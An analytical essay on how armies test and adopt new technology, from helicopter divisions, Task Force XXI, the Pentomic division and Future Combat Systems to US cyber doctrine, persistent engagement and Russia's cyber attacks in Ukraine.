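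On 14 November helicopters landed one of its battalions at a clearing called X-Ray in the Ia Drang valley, putting more than 300 men on the ground in 90 minutes. The battalion lost 79 killed and 121 wounded in two days, and the Americans estimated enemy deaths at more than 600. On 17 November the North Vietnamese attacked another of the division's battalions as it marched to a second clearing, and killed about 150 men. The trials had correctly shown that helicopters could bring infantry to the battle quickly, but once there, the troops still had to fight on foot, often against an enemy they had not located.

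### A manual four years late

The Army published a manual on airmobile operations in September 1963, based mostly on the Howze Board's ideas. Its instructions for preparing a landing zone covered marking or removing obstacles but not the use of artillery. At Landing Zone X-Ray, artillery, rocket helicopters and gunships fired on the area in turn before the troops landed, which a staff officer there called the "hairiest part of any operation".

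The division had to write its own procedures, some of which contradicted the manual, and even its own definitions of "landing zone" and "pickup zone." Other units in Vietnam did not always have the same procedures, so helicopter crews worked differently depending on which unit they were supporting. The next edition of the manual, published in October 1967, finally included two pages on fire support, along with drills the division had worked out in 1963 and 1964.

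According to the U.S. Army War College monograph, no procedure existed for moving lessons from the test unit into doctrine while tests were under way. Distance does not explain the delay, since the division had trained at the same post as the school responsible for the manual. The delay mattered more because the division lost 30 per cent of its people just before it left for Vietnam, and its leaders there changed every year.

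### The digital brigade

The US Army set up Task Force XXI to find out what would happen if every vehicle in a brigade shared the same map. It put computers and satellite positioning in more than 900 vehicles and linked them by radio, so each crew could see friendly vehicles and known enemy ones on a screen. The brigade trained for about a year in Texas, then spent two weeks in March 1997 facing the Army's best opposing force at the National Training Center in California. Hanna (1997) reports in *Task Force XXI* that the brigade tried 72 new devices and ideas, with 1,200 contractors on hand to keep the equipment working.

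The Pentagon's test office found that the computers had not made the brigade deadlier, faster or better at surviving. Although the system was meant to show soldiers where their own side was, the Associated Press (1997) reported 32 "friendly fire" kills in the exercise, compared with 28 in the previous three combined. Many messages never arrived, and a map that shows only some friendly vehicles may be worse than no map if crews trust it.

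A spokesman for the division replied that this was an experiment and nobody was supposed to pass or fail. That is reasonable, and the experiment produced useful findings. Soldiers liked being able to see friendly positions. The system helped senior commanders more than troops in combat, who had no time to look at a screen and preferred to talk by radio. A $20,000 computer worked as well as a $100,000 military version. Infantrymen on foot would have needed 70 pounds of batteries a day. But the opposing force had orders not to jam or hack the network, so the exercise could not show whether the system would survive against a capable enemy.

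In *Battlefield Automation* (1998), Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), were more concerned about the Army's decision to move the system into full development in July 1997, four months after the exercise. Evaluators had found that the brigade lacked adequate tactics, techniques and procedures for the new equipment and had trained too little as a unit. Tank programme officials said that crews needed about 12 months to become proficient with new software, but the schedule allowed three months before the main test.

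The Army hypothesized that combining the right technology and doctrine would make its forces deadlier, faster and more likely to survive. It planned to equip a whole division with the technology by December 2000, before it could know whether this was true. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1999) reported that the decisive test was scheduled for November 2001 and that the Army meant to spend $20.8 billion on digital systems between 2000 and 2005. Earlier field evaluations had been inconclusive, according to Nextgov's *GAO report* (1999).

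Later evidence was more favourable, though less rigorous. *Army's first digitized division touts success at war game* (Onley, 2001) quotes a brigade commander who said the improved system let him make quicker and better decisions. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, evaluated the system mainly by interviewing and surveying soldiers who had used it there. It warned that wartime use is generally a poor way to test equipment, because troops are already relying on it. The Army seems to have been right about the most popular feature, the map of friendly positions, but it was lucky to find this out in wars where the enemy could do little to disrupt the network.

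### Why armies accept some results and not others

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen argues that armed forces seldom make big changes unless civilian leaders force them to, which happens when a foreign threat grows and often with help from dissenting officers. His best example is British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers put money into fighters although the Air Staff preferred bombers. His theory also helps explain what happened to British tanks. The same ministers had little reason to rescue armoured doctrine, because they feared air attack most and, until early 1939, did not want to send a large army to the Continent.

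Posen's theory only partly fits the helicopter division. McNamara's intervention gave the Army money and urgency, but Gavin, Howze and Vanderpool had already been working on the idea for years. The theory does not fit Task Force XXI at all, because the Soviet Union had collapsed, the threat was lower than it had been for decades, and the generals themselves were the strongest supporters.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argues that peacetime change succeeds when respected senior officers develop a new theory of how to win and then create a path to promotion for younger officers who specialise in it. Army helicopters, one of his cases, fit this theory well. Howze was an old cavalryman who became the Army's first director of aviation in 1955 and learned to fly. His board wanted to raise the number of Army aviators from 11,500 to 20,800. Britain, by contrast, mechanised its cavalry,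 which gave many of the new armoured units to officers from outside the tank corps. Rosen's theory explains less about the digital brigade, because its computers were a tool for every branch and the Army adopted them without building a separate career around them.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that whether a country adopts an innovation, once somebody has demonstrated it, depends on how much it costs and how far the organisation has to change. Forces that spend on experiments and are not too set in their ways find the change easier. Aberystwyth University's *From Matildas to MBTs* gives cost as the main material reason why the British Army did not adopt the ideas of Fuller and his fellow theorist Basil Liddell Hart. But Germany started later and with no tanks, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Horowitz's point about organisations is more helpful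 here, because the Treaty of Versailles had reduced the German army to a small force, and when it expanded in the 1930s it could build armoured divisions without first converting dozens of old regiments.

All three theories address whether a force changes much more than whether the change is good. Sickler (2021) objects in *The Technology Triad* that in existing models, militaries resist change until an outsider pushes them. This criticism is not quite fair to Rosen, but Task Force XXI supports it. In 1997 the US Army was so eager to change that a poor test result barely slowed it.

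### Newer experimental units

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to try out uncrewed vessels and AI software in the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. It faced a real adversary from the start. In 2022 Iranian forces twice seized small American sail drones and gave them back when US warships intervened. The Navy formed a similar task force in Europe in 2024, before it had much doctrine for such units. That year it also created an enlisted career for robotics specialists, the kind of step Rosen considers essential. In December 2025 the Navy launched a one-way attack drone from the USS Santa Barbara in the Persian Gulf. The launch showed that the drone could take off from a ship of that type, but did not test tactics against an enemy.

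The US Army began its "Transformation in Contact" programme in 2024 with three infantry brigades. It gave them small drones, electronic warfare equipment, light vehicles and simpler communications, and sent them to fight opposing forces at training centres in Louisiana, Hawaii and Germany. The trials led very quickly to a much larger reorganisation. The German exercise took place in early 2025, and by May the Army had announced that it would convert its other infantry brigades to a similar design. Tactics, techniques and procedures can also spread quickly, because the Army's lessons-learned centre circulates observations from the training centres without waiting for a new manual. The most useful evidence would come from people outside the programme comparing these brigades with ordinary ones that had faced the same opponents.

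The Air Force opened its Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, in June 2025. Its job is to work out how uncrewed combat aircraft should fly and fight alongside crewed fighters, and to have tactics, techniques and procedures ready when squadrons receive the aircraft. The unit had to start with simulators because neither of the two competing prototypes had flown. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A at the end of October. The controllers at Biggin Hill had also started without their main equipment, but they had real aircraft to direct, while a simulated aircraft behaves only as its programmers expect.

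## What happens when an army reorganises around a technology too early?

An experimental unit limits the damage from a mistake, because the rest of the army keeps its old organisation during the trial. The US Army has twice gone much further. In 1956 it began to rebuild its infantry divisions for a nuclear battlefield, and in 2003 it committed to a new kind of brigade that would rely on sensors and a computer network for much of the protection armour usually provides. It gave up the first design after about five years and cancelled the second after six. Neither fought a battle, so the best evidence that a bold reorganisation can make an army fight worse comes from Britain's tanks in North Africa.

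### The Pentomic division

Armies had long taught commanders to concentrate their troops to win decisively, but concentrated troops were vulnerable to nuclear weapons. Army Times' *Should the Army Bring Back the Pentomic Division* (2025) describes how the Army tried to solve this problem with self-contained units that would assemble for an operation and then disperse. The "pentomic" division, whose name combined "penta" and "atomic", replaced the infantry division's three regiments with five "battle groups". If a bomb destroyed one group, the division would lose a fifth of its infantry instead of a third.

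The Army also wanted to protect its budget at a time when the Eisenhower administration was relying on nuclear weapons to hold down military spending and money was moving to the other services. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, wanted a division that looked useful in an atomic war and could travel by air. He modelled it on the airborne divisions of the Second World War.

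According to Military Wiki, a colonel commanded each battle group and captains commanded its companies. Each group had four rifle companies at first and five later, plus a mortar battery and a headquarters company. *Lessons from the Past and a Vision of the Future* (Terpeluk, 1995) explains that the Army had abolished the infantry battalion headquarters, the level between the regiment and the company. In the old division, three regimental and nine battalion headquarters had directed 27 rifle companies. In the new one, five headquarters directed 20 and later 25. Orders passed through one fewer level, but each colonel had to control six or seven units, plus any attached tanks and engineers, over a much larger area with 1950s radios.

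The Army had already rehearsed part of an atomic battle in the Nevada desert, during the exercise Desert Rock V in the spring of 1953. Eight volunteers crouched in trenches 2,000 metres from a bomb at least twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Two brigades waited another 2,000 metres back, then attacked towards an objective near the site of the explosion. *The Pentomic Transition* reports that all eight volunteers survived. The exercise suggested that troops could advance soon after a nuclear strike. But it could not show whether a scattered division could find its enemy, gather in time and scatter again, because everybody knew when and where the bomb would explode and nobody was fighting back.

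The new divisions did badly in Army evaluations. On paper they had 33 per cent more troops in front-line roles, but The National Interest's *How the U.S. Military Planned to Crush Russia if World War III* reports that commanders often had to move those troops back to supply work because support services were understaffed. The battle groups also lacked mobility, a serious fault in a design that depended on moving quickly between dispersed positions. War on the Rocks adds that the division was too light for conventional combat, and that even in the nuclear war it was built for, its headquarters could not properly control nuclear weapons once its units had dispersed.

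Some of the weapons also arrived too late. The Davy Crockett, a small launcher that gave infantry their own nuclear warhead, reached units in 1961, the same year the Army approved a new structure called ROAD. ROAD restored the battalions and grouped them under three brigade headquarters. The Kennedy administration wanted forces that could fight without nuclear weapons, and the Pentomic division was poorly suited to that.

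In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) uses the Pentomic episode to argue against reorganising around AI yet. The United States abandoned the Pentomic infantry division, which depended on tactical nuclear weapons, but kept thousands of those weapons in Europe for decades. Plummer is wrong to say that it soon abandoned the weapons too. Plummer also says the transformation took nearly a decade, which is about right if that includes the conversion back.

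The division tried to solve a real problem that has since returned. Army Times points out that fear of drones has made soldiers in Ukraine disperse into groups as small as four to six, making it hard to gather enough of them for an attack.

### Future Combat Systems

In the 1990s the US Army worried that its heavy brigades would arrive too late for the next war. An Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons and usually travels by sea. The Army wanted a brigade that could deploy within 96 hours, with vehicles that weighed less than 20 tons and fit in a C-130 transport aircraft. Such vehicles could not carry enough armour to survive a hit from a modern anti-tank weapon, so the Army planned to rely on information about the enemy to protect them.

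By 2009 the programme consisted of 14 types of crewed vehicle, drone, ground robot, sensor and missile launcher, connected by a network. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) describes its central idea as an attempt "to replace mass with superior information". Soldiers would see the enemy first and hit him before he could shoot. If he did shoot, an interceptor on the vehicle would destroy the incoming round, and light armour would stop whatever was left.

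The case for layered protection was that the layers' failure rates multiply. To use invented figures, suppose that an enemy gets a shot at a vehicle in 10 per cent of encounters, that the interceptor misses 20 per cent of the rounds, and that the armour fails against half of those that get through. The vehicle is then lost in 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent, of encounters. But the calculation works only if an attack has to get through all three layers. A bomb buried in a road may go unnoticed, and an interceptor built to stop rockets will not stop it. That leaves only the armour, which in this example fails half the time.

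RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, traces how these assumptions became requirements. The early war games were meant to identify problems, but over time the Army came to treat them as proof of the concept, even though the games had assumed the technology would work. Technical experts either had no part in the process or went unheard. Some warned that the vehicles' weight limit was too close to the most a C-130 could carry. But the weight limit and transport by C-130 were the only requirements the Army had declared non-negotiable, and it had promised so much in public that it found them hard to give up.

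The Army began full development in May 2003. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-point scale of readiness. At level 6, engineers have tested a prototype in a relevant environment. At level 7, the prototype has the form and function of the finished product and has worked in realistic conditions. Pentagon policy preferred level 7 before development began. GAO's figures show how far the programme was from that:

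| Readiness of critical technologies | May 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 | January 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or higher | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| Level 5 or lower | 42 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Total on the list | 52 | 46 | 44 | 44 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the Army had removed some technologies from the list and independent reviewers had yet to confirm 13 of the level 6 ratings it gave in 2009. GAO had also warned of problems early. In August 2003 its *FCS Program Issues* called many of the technologies "significantly immature", and in March 2006 its *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that the programme still lacked knowledge it should have had before development started.

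The network was the most important part and one of the least tested. By early 2009 the Army had tried it with 30 radios, while a brigade might need 5,000. Networks of this kind slow down as they grow, so the test was a poor guide to how a brigade's network would perform. No field exercise had yet tested the whole sequence of seeing first, deciding first and shooting first.

Meanwhile the Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. RAND concludes that no intelligence the Army could have obtained at the time would have replaced physical protection there. The programme's planners had assumed that a force built to fight other armies would dominate in any kind of war, and they were slow to change their minds. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, announced that he would cancel the vehicles, and the programme ended that year. The Army had estimated that the full programme would cost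 $159 billion. It had spent about 60 per cent of the development money, and the most expensive development work was still ahead. Plummer estimates that the failure cost tens of billions of dollars.

The Army moved some of the drones, robots, sensors and network equipment to other programmes. It kept the vehicle design work for a successor, the Ground Combat Vehicle, which it cancelled in 2014. RAND still judges the Army's intent "largely correct", mainly because the Army tried to design a brigade as a whole instead of buying each vehicle separately. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not justify the central decision to trade armour for information.

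### Kuo's argument that innovation can weaken an army

The political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, that a force usually gives up something old to make room for something new, and may lose more than it gains. He is responding to the common assumption that armies lose because they refuse to change. He thinks a net loss is most likely when a force's commitments are growing while its money and manpower shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". A government could drop some of the commitments or pay for a larger force, but both are unpopular, and a new way of fighting that promises more for less looks like a way to avoid the choice.

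In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, Kuo (2021) expects three faults to follow. Officers propose to replace existing arms instead of adding to them, interpret weak evidence too generously, and adopt the new method before anyone has answered its critics. In war, the new method disappoints, and commanders have to relearn the skills the force has lost and would otherwise have fallen back on. Kuo thinks a service facing only one of the two pressures has less reason to gamble, though he does not predict that it will innovate well.

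His main case is the British Army between the wars. The empire had grown to cover a quarter of the world's land, while the Army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years of the armistice. Tank enthusiasts proposed a force almost entirely of tanks as a cheaper way to handle great wars, colonial revolts and even riots. The trials should have made them more cautious. In the closing exercise of 1927, an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and reached the high ground before Britain's experimental mechanised force. In 1928 the same division, now with some tanks and armoured cars, fought the force to a stalemate. The theorist Basil Liddell Hart concluded that the force had too many vehicles that were not tanks. The last armoured division designed before the war had only one infantry battalion, but four became standard during the war.

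Kuo tests the argument on the fighting in the North African desert from February 1941 to November 1942, because Britain should have had the advantage there. It usually had more tanks, infantry and artillery than its enemy, its troops had trained in the desert, and the open ground suited fast tanks. He leaves out Britain's earlier victories over a weak Italian army and the period after American troops landed, since both would confuse the comparison.

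Until June 1942 the British either lost or won with very heavy losses. Kuo links their improvement after that to the return of methods from 1918. Before the second battle of El Alamein that October, General Bernard Montgomery had his infantry, gunners and tank crews rehearse together. The artillery brought back the creeping barrage, shellfire that moves forward just ahead of the infantry. Montgomery expected the battle to last 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. It lasted 12 days, with 13,110 casualties.

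Kuo also considers other explanations. Erwin Rommel commanded the Germans for most of the period, through both victories and defeats, so his skill alone cannot explain the change. A lack of practice with tanks cannot explain it either, since the Germans had even less practice.

This before-and-after comparison of the same army is the most persuasive part of Kuo's argument, but more than doctrine changed in 1942. By El Alamein the British had better anti-tank guns, some 250 new American Sherman tanks and about twice as many men and tanks as the enemy, who was short of fuel. Superior numbers had not saved them earlier, but better guns would have helped under any doctrine. Searle also disagrees about the timing, finding that British tank doctrine was sound until 1935. If so, the decisions of the later 1930s did more damage than the gamble of the 1920s.

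*Military Magic* also compares the Pentomic division with its ROAD successor. The Pentomic case fits the theory well, since the Army of the 1950s had worldwide commitments and a shrinking budget. Future Combat Systems fits less well, because the Army's budget grew quickly after 2001. The program still had all three faults, so strong enthusiasm among senior leaders may be enough to cause them.

### The price of waiting

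Other scholars see more danger in moving too slowly. Stephen Rosen searched for clear cases of bad innovation in the US military, found none, and concluded that its mistakes had come from failing to innovate. The Pentomic division looks like a counterexample, but it never fought a war, so nobody can prove that it would have lost one. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich goes further than Rosen and argues that disruptive innovation decides the fate of great powers. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of Krepinevich's book, describes military history as a long game of "catch-up", in which a state that finds a better weapon or method can win until its rivals copy it.

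In 1941 the US Army created a separate force of tank destroyers to deal with enemy tanks, which was a new and untested concept. The Army assumed that its own tanks would not normally fight German tanks. War on the Rocks reports that one American army group lost some 4,000 tanks between the Normandy landings and the end of the war. Guns, mines and hand-held rockets destroyed many of them, so the assumption explains only part of the loss. The Army's tanks in 1944 are a common example of the cost of falling behind, but the assumption was not simply outdated, because it relied on the new tank destroyers.

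The British carrier fleet is a better example. It lost its early lead because its air groups were small and control was divided. Some forces did well after reorganising before any war had tested the new idea, including Germany with its tank divisions, Fighter Command with radar and the US Army with its first helicopter division.

These forces limited how much they depended on the new idea. Most of the German army still walked and moved its supplies by horse, and the tank divisions used infantry and artillery methods from 1918. Fighter Command kept its ground observers, and the US Army began with a single helicopter division. The Germans had considered two more radical plans. They dropped the first, a small professional army that would strike before the enemy could mobilise, when a crisis in 1923 exposed flaws in its assumptions. They dropped the second, a guerrilla war against invaders, after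 it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929.

### Which bets can an army recover from?

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much what the army keeps. Suppose that a reorganisation is worth *G* if the technology works and costs *L* if it does not, and that *p* is the chance that it works. On average the reorganisation pays only if

p > L / (G + L)

If failure would do four times as much harm as success would do good, an army needs to be more than 80 per cent sure the technology will work before it reorganises. If failure would do only a quarter as much harm, it needs to be more than 20 per cent sure. An army that expects a rival to adopt the technology first should count the harm it would avoid by reorganising as part of the gain from success. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but an army can usually do more to limit the harm from failure than to raise the chance of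 success.

The surest way to reduce *L* is to keep the old capability until the new one has been shown to work. Under Future Combat Systems, the Army planned to replace nearly everything except its Special Forces, Rangers and airborne troops. But the new vehicles never reached production, so the Army still had its tanks and armoured carriers when the programme collapsed. It had lost money and years of work but could still fight. The outcome could have been much worse, because under the schedule Congress would have received the first request for money to produce the core systems in February 2010, before most of the prototypes had arrived. Requests for the whole programme would have passed $50 billion by 2013.

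The Pentomic reorganisation was riskier because the Army carried it out. The new divisions had no infantry battalions, so an officer could go from commanding a company as a captain to commanding a battle group as a colonel, with no intermediate command to prepare him. Had this lasted a generation, few infantry officers would have known how to run a battalion. The Army changed back while many of its officers still remembered how. Its armoured divisions had kept their battalions and a flexible way of grouping them, which became a model for ROAD. The Army was also fortunate that no large war began in those years.

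Britain discovered its mistake in battle, but could recover because it had room to retreat, allies to resupply it and gunners who could revive the methods of 1918. France, with the enemy on its border, had only six weeks to adapt in 1940 before it was defeated.

Armies can also plan for having to stop a programme. RAND recommends that independent teams challenge a programme's assumptions before full development begins. GAO wanted the Army to divide Future Combat Systems into stages, each useful even if the next was never completed.

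## How was doctrine written for cyber operations that few could see?

The Pentomic division never fought a war, but many officers watched it struggle on exercises. Cyber operations, by contrast, have been used for decades. Governments break into each other's computer networks to steal information, disrupt equipment or prepare to do so later, but very few of the people who write or read doctrine know what most of these operations achieved.

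Some of the secrecy is unavoidable. An attacker needs a way into the target's network, called access, and usually loses it once the defender notices. The defender may also close it by accident when updating software or replacing a machine. If the chance of this is 10 per cent a month, the chance that the access still works after a year is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. If a plan needs three such accesses in unrelated networks, the chance that all three still work is about 2 per cent. Commanders cannot stockpile accesses for years or test a few of them, as they can with shells.

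The effects are also hard to predict, because they depend on how the defender has set up the machines and whether copies of the data exist elsewhere. Malicious software can spread beyond its target. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It reached companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Before 2022, no large war had shown what cyber attacks could add to an invasion.

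### An exercise and a task force

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes three phases. The team first attacked power grids and emergency telephone lines in American cities, then military networks. The third phase, which stayed secret until 2018, involved physical attacks, including hostage-taking at satellite-tracking sites and a ship hijacking by role-players.

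The team used ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. Keith Abernethy, who chose its targets, recalled that the defenders were on the run by the third day, although the team had done only about 30 per cent of what it could have. The exercise was strong evidence that military networks were vulnerable, because the team really broke into them and disrupted command and control, but much weaker evidence about the power grid, because the blackouts were fictional. Byron, a Marine general, noted that the defenders struggled to tell a crime from a directed attack, which made it hard to decide whether the police or the military should respond.

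Early in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, real intruders entered Pentagon computers. They turned out to be two Californian teenagers and an Israeli hacker. A military briefing on the case, which was code-named Solar Sunrise, concluded that the intrusions had confirmed the exercise's findings. According to the briefing, held by the National Security Archive, legal questions were still open, there was no effective warning system, and the tools for detecting intruders were inadequate.

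On 23 July 1998 the Joint Chiefs ordered the creation of the first US joint cyber task force, Joint Task Force – Computer Network Defense. An account in the National Security Archive describes it as an answer to the question "Who's in charge". Air Force Major General John Campbell led the task force, and its plan stated that it "will not initiate offensive action", according to a briefing in the National Security Archive's *JTF Computer Network Defense* records. In an August 1999 article kept by the Federation of American Scientists, Campbell called it the first Pentagon-wide organisation that could direct the services to defend their networks. Officials were then counting 80 to 100 computer "events" a day, about ten of which needed further analysis.

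Setting up the task force raised a question the services had not yet had to settle, which was who would command their systems during an attack. Under the draft plan, the task force would automatically gain authority over the systems of any unit that reached a certain level of alert. The Navy objected, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019). Central control would make the response to an attack more consistent, but it could disrupt the unit's other work. For example, a captain in the middle of an operation might reasonably prefer to keep using a compromised network rather than lose it. The Navy also objected to a draft that gave both top posts to Air Force officers.

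### Three editions of JP 3-12

After several reorganisations, the task force's successor became part of US Cyber Command in 2010. The first joint publication on cyberspace operations, JP 3-12, followed in 2013.

| Edition | Who could read it | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | People with a security clearance, then the public from 2014 | First joint doctrine on the subject |
| June 2018 | Everyone, except for a classified appendix | Cyber Command as a full combatant command; the Cyber Mission Force, its operational teams; more on command and control and on planning |
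| December 2022 | Holders of a Pentagon identity card | A definition of "expeditionary" cyberspace operations |

Most of the changes in 2018 concerned organisation. C4ISRNET's *DoD makes significant updates to cyber operations doctrine* (2018) explains that the head of Cyber Command, who had previously worked through Strategic Command, now coordinated cyber operations across the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-12* also added a discussion of information as a joint function, on a par with fires or movement.

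The 2022 edition covered operations that require people to go near the target, for example to reach a network with no internet connection. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reports that this was the first time formal doctrine had defined such work. The edition is unclassified, but the public cannot read it. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-12, Cyberspace Operations* gives an indirect view, because it describes how the Air Force brought its own manual into line with the edition. The Air Force had last made substantive revisions to that manual in 2011.

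Doctrine also affects which jobs carry prestige. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021) traces the military's efforts to establish network attack and defence as a kind of warfighting, and argues that routine security work received less prestige. The people who maintain and secure networks are the first line of defence, but the military has tended to undervalue them because they focus on infrastructure rather than an enemy.

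### From restraint to persistent engagement

Until 2018 the United States treated military cyber attacks as exceptional and relied heavily on the threat of retaliation to deter opponents. That year the military gained authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity, and Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", meaning continuous operations against opponents' networks. In one early case, Cyber Command reportedly cut a Russian propaganda company's internet connection briefly around the November 2018 elections.

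The main theorists of the approach were Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, and the political scientist Richard Harknett. They accepted that deterrence suits armed conflict, including cyber attacks that amount to it. But most hostile activity stays well below that level. An opponent can gain a great deal over time by stealing designs or entering a power company's network in many small steps, none of which would justify a war. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), they criticise earlier policy and scholarship for concentrating on attacks that might destroy things or kill people.

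Fischerkeller and Harknett's remedy, summarised in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* (2019), was to keep finding and exploiting vulnerabilities before the opponent could. They did not expect this to lead to war. They adapted an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who had argued that rivals can fight within limits they have not openly negotiated. In their version, "agreed competition", both sides want the gains available below the level of armed conflict, so both have a reason to stay below it. Each side learns from repeated contact what the other will tolerate. Fischerkeller later warned in *War on the Rocks* against applying nuclear and conventional concepts to cyberspace uncritically, and said that he and Harknett had adjusted Kahn's idea.

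#### Could it escalate?

One critic in Lawfare replied that cyber conflict had stayed limited for three decades under particular political conditions, and might not remain limited as international crises multiplied. Another, Hollis, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that dozens of states were building cyber forces without agreed norms, which was "a recipe for an inadvertent escalation". Jim Miller and Neal Pollard supported the strategy in Lawfare but doubted that states have a separate agreed competition for cyberspace. A government can, after all, respond to a hack with sanctions or an air strike.

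Secrecy makes the theory harder to rely on, because tacit bargaining works only if each side notices what the other does and interprets it correctly, and hackers try not to be noticed. A government that finds foreign software in its power grid cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. It may have weeks to find out in peacetime but only hours in a crisis.

In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller (2021) himself limits the optimistic case. He points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and that research gives no basis for confidence that such operations would not escalate one. The record since 2018 therefore supports the claim that routine operations can stay limited, but it offers little evidence about a crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

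#### How would anyone know whether it works?

In 2019 Jason Healey, a historian of cyber conflict, and Neil Jenkins pointed out that there was no standard way to measure whether the new policy was suppressing attacks or encouraging them. A simple count of known intrusions could make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose opponents make 100 intrusions a year and defenders detect 40 per cent of them. If the policy cuts intrusions to 80 but also raises the detection rate to 60 per cent, known intrusions rise from 40 to 48.

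Cyber Command mostly publishes figures for its own activity. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), its commander reports more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025, in which American teams searched partner countries' networks for intruders with the hosts' consent. He credits the missions with constraining opponents but gives no measure of how much. *Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee* (Sutton, 2026) describes two Chinese state-sponsored groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, whose intrusions into American infrastructure persisted after they were discovered. Eight years of persistent engagement did not stop China from preparing to disrupt American military logistics, but this does not prove that the approach failed, since nobody knows what China would have done without it.

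### What Russia's cyber attacks did in Ukraine

Many analysts expected cyber attacks to cripple Ukraine when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Their expectation was reasonable, because Russian hackers had cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in 2015, and the NotPetya malware had spread through Ukraine in 2017.

The most successful early attack came about an hour before the invasion. Russian hackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. As a result, a manufacturer in Germany lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The effect on the fighting is less clear. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, spoke in March 2022 of a huge loss of communications, but that September he said the army had relied mainly on land lines, with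 the satellite service as a backup.

Cyberattacks on electricity achieved less. In April 2022 Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, planted software designed to switch off high-voltage substations. Ukrainian defenders and the Slovak security company ESET found it, and Ukrainian officials reported no blackout. In October the unit caused a power cut by attacking a substation, according to the security company Mandiant. But Russian missiles hitting power facilities across the country at the same time did far more damage.

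In a bigger attack in December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, some for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May, but that the attack had not seriously affected military communications.

These cases count strongly against the idea that a cyber attack would decide the war at the start. They fit a more modest doctrine, in which hackers prepare for months and then disrupt something at a useful moment. Sutton credits Ukraine's defences, which had American and private support, with limiting the effect of some of the most destructive attacks. An American team had been working with Ukrainian defenders since December 2021. Another explanation is that Russia had less need to hack power stations once it was bombing them. Both explanations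 are plausible, and the public evidence is not enough to tell how much each one mattered. That evidence also leaves out most spying, which may have mattered more to the fighting than any of these attacks.

### Cyber Command since 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Pentagon announced CYBERCOM 2.0, an overhaul of its cyber forces and mainly of how it manages their personnel, according to *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026). According to the Department of War's *Cybercom Public Summary*, operators might spend three years in a critical cyber job before having to move to an unrelated one, and many left instead. Operators are now supposed to have long careers in the field, with specialised training and extra pay.

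The overhaul creates separate bodies for recruitment, advanced training and innovation, all of which Rudd described in April 2026 as still under construction. The innovation body, the Cyber Innovation Warfare Center, matters most for doctrine because it will develop doctrine, tactics, techniques and procedures, as well as technology, in close contact with the operational teams. This arrangement could avoid the kind of delay that kept the helicopter division's lessons out of the Army's manual. But the Pentagon plans to judge the new model by retention, readiness and how quickly it delivers new capabilities, none of which measure whether an operation affected an opponent.

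The force is also too small for what the doctrine now requires. Rudd told the Senate that the Pentagon had not fully foreseen the need for sustained operations when it set up Cyber Command in 2010 and authorised its teams in 2012. In September 2026 Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, said that demand for cyber operations far exceeded supply (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The command also went nearly a year without a Senate-confirmed leader (Council on Foreign Relations, *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*). Some lawmakers want a separate cyber service, which two think tanks estimate would cost $10 billion and take at least a year to create (Stassis 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*).

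Officials also want commanders to plan cyber operations alongside air strikes. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reports that they have cited recent operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples. In January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, during a power cut that President Trump attributed to a cyber attack. Otto notes that experts thought cyber operations might have played a part, but the visible physical attacks alone could explain the outage. Rudd praised his command's contribution without saying what it did. Sutton nevertheless told Congress that there was "no better example" of what she wanted cyber forces to do.

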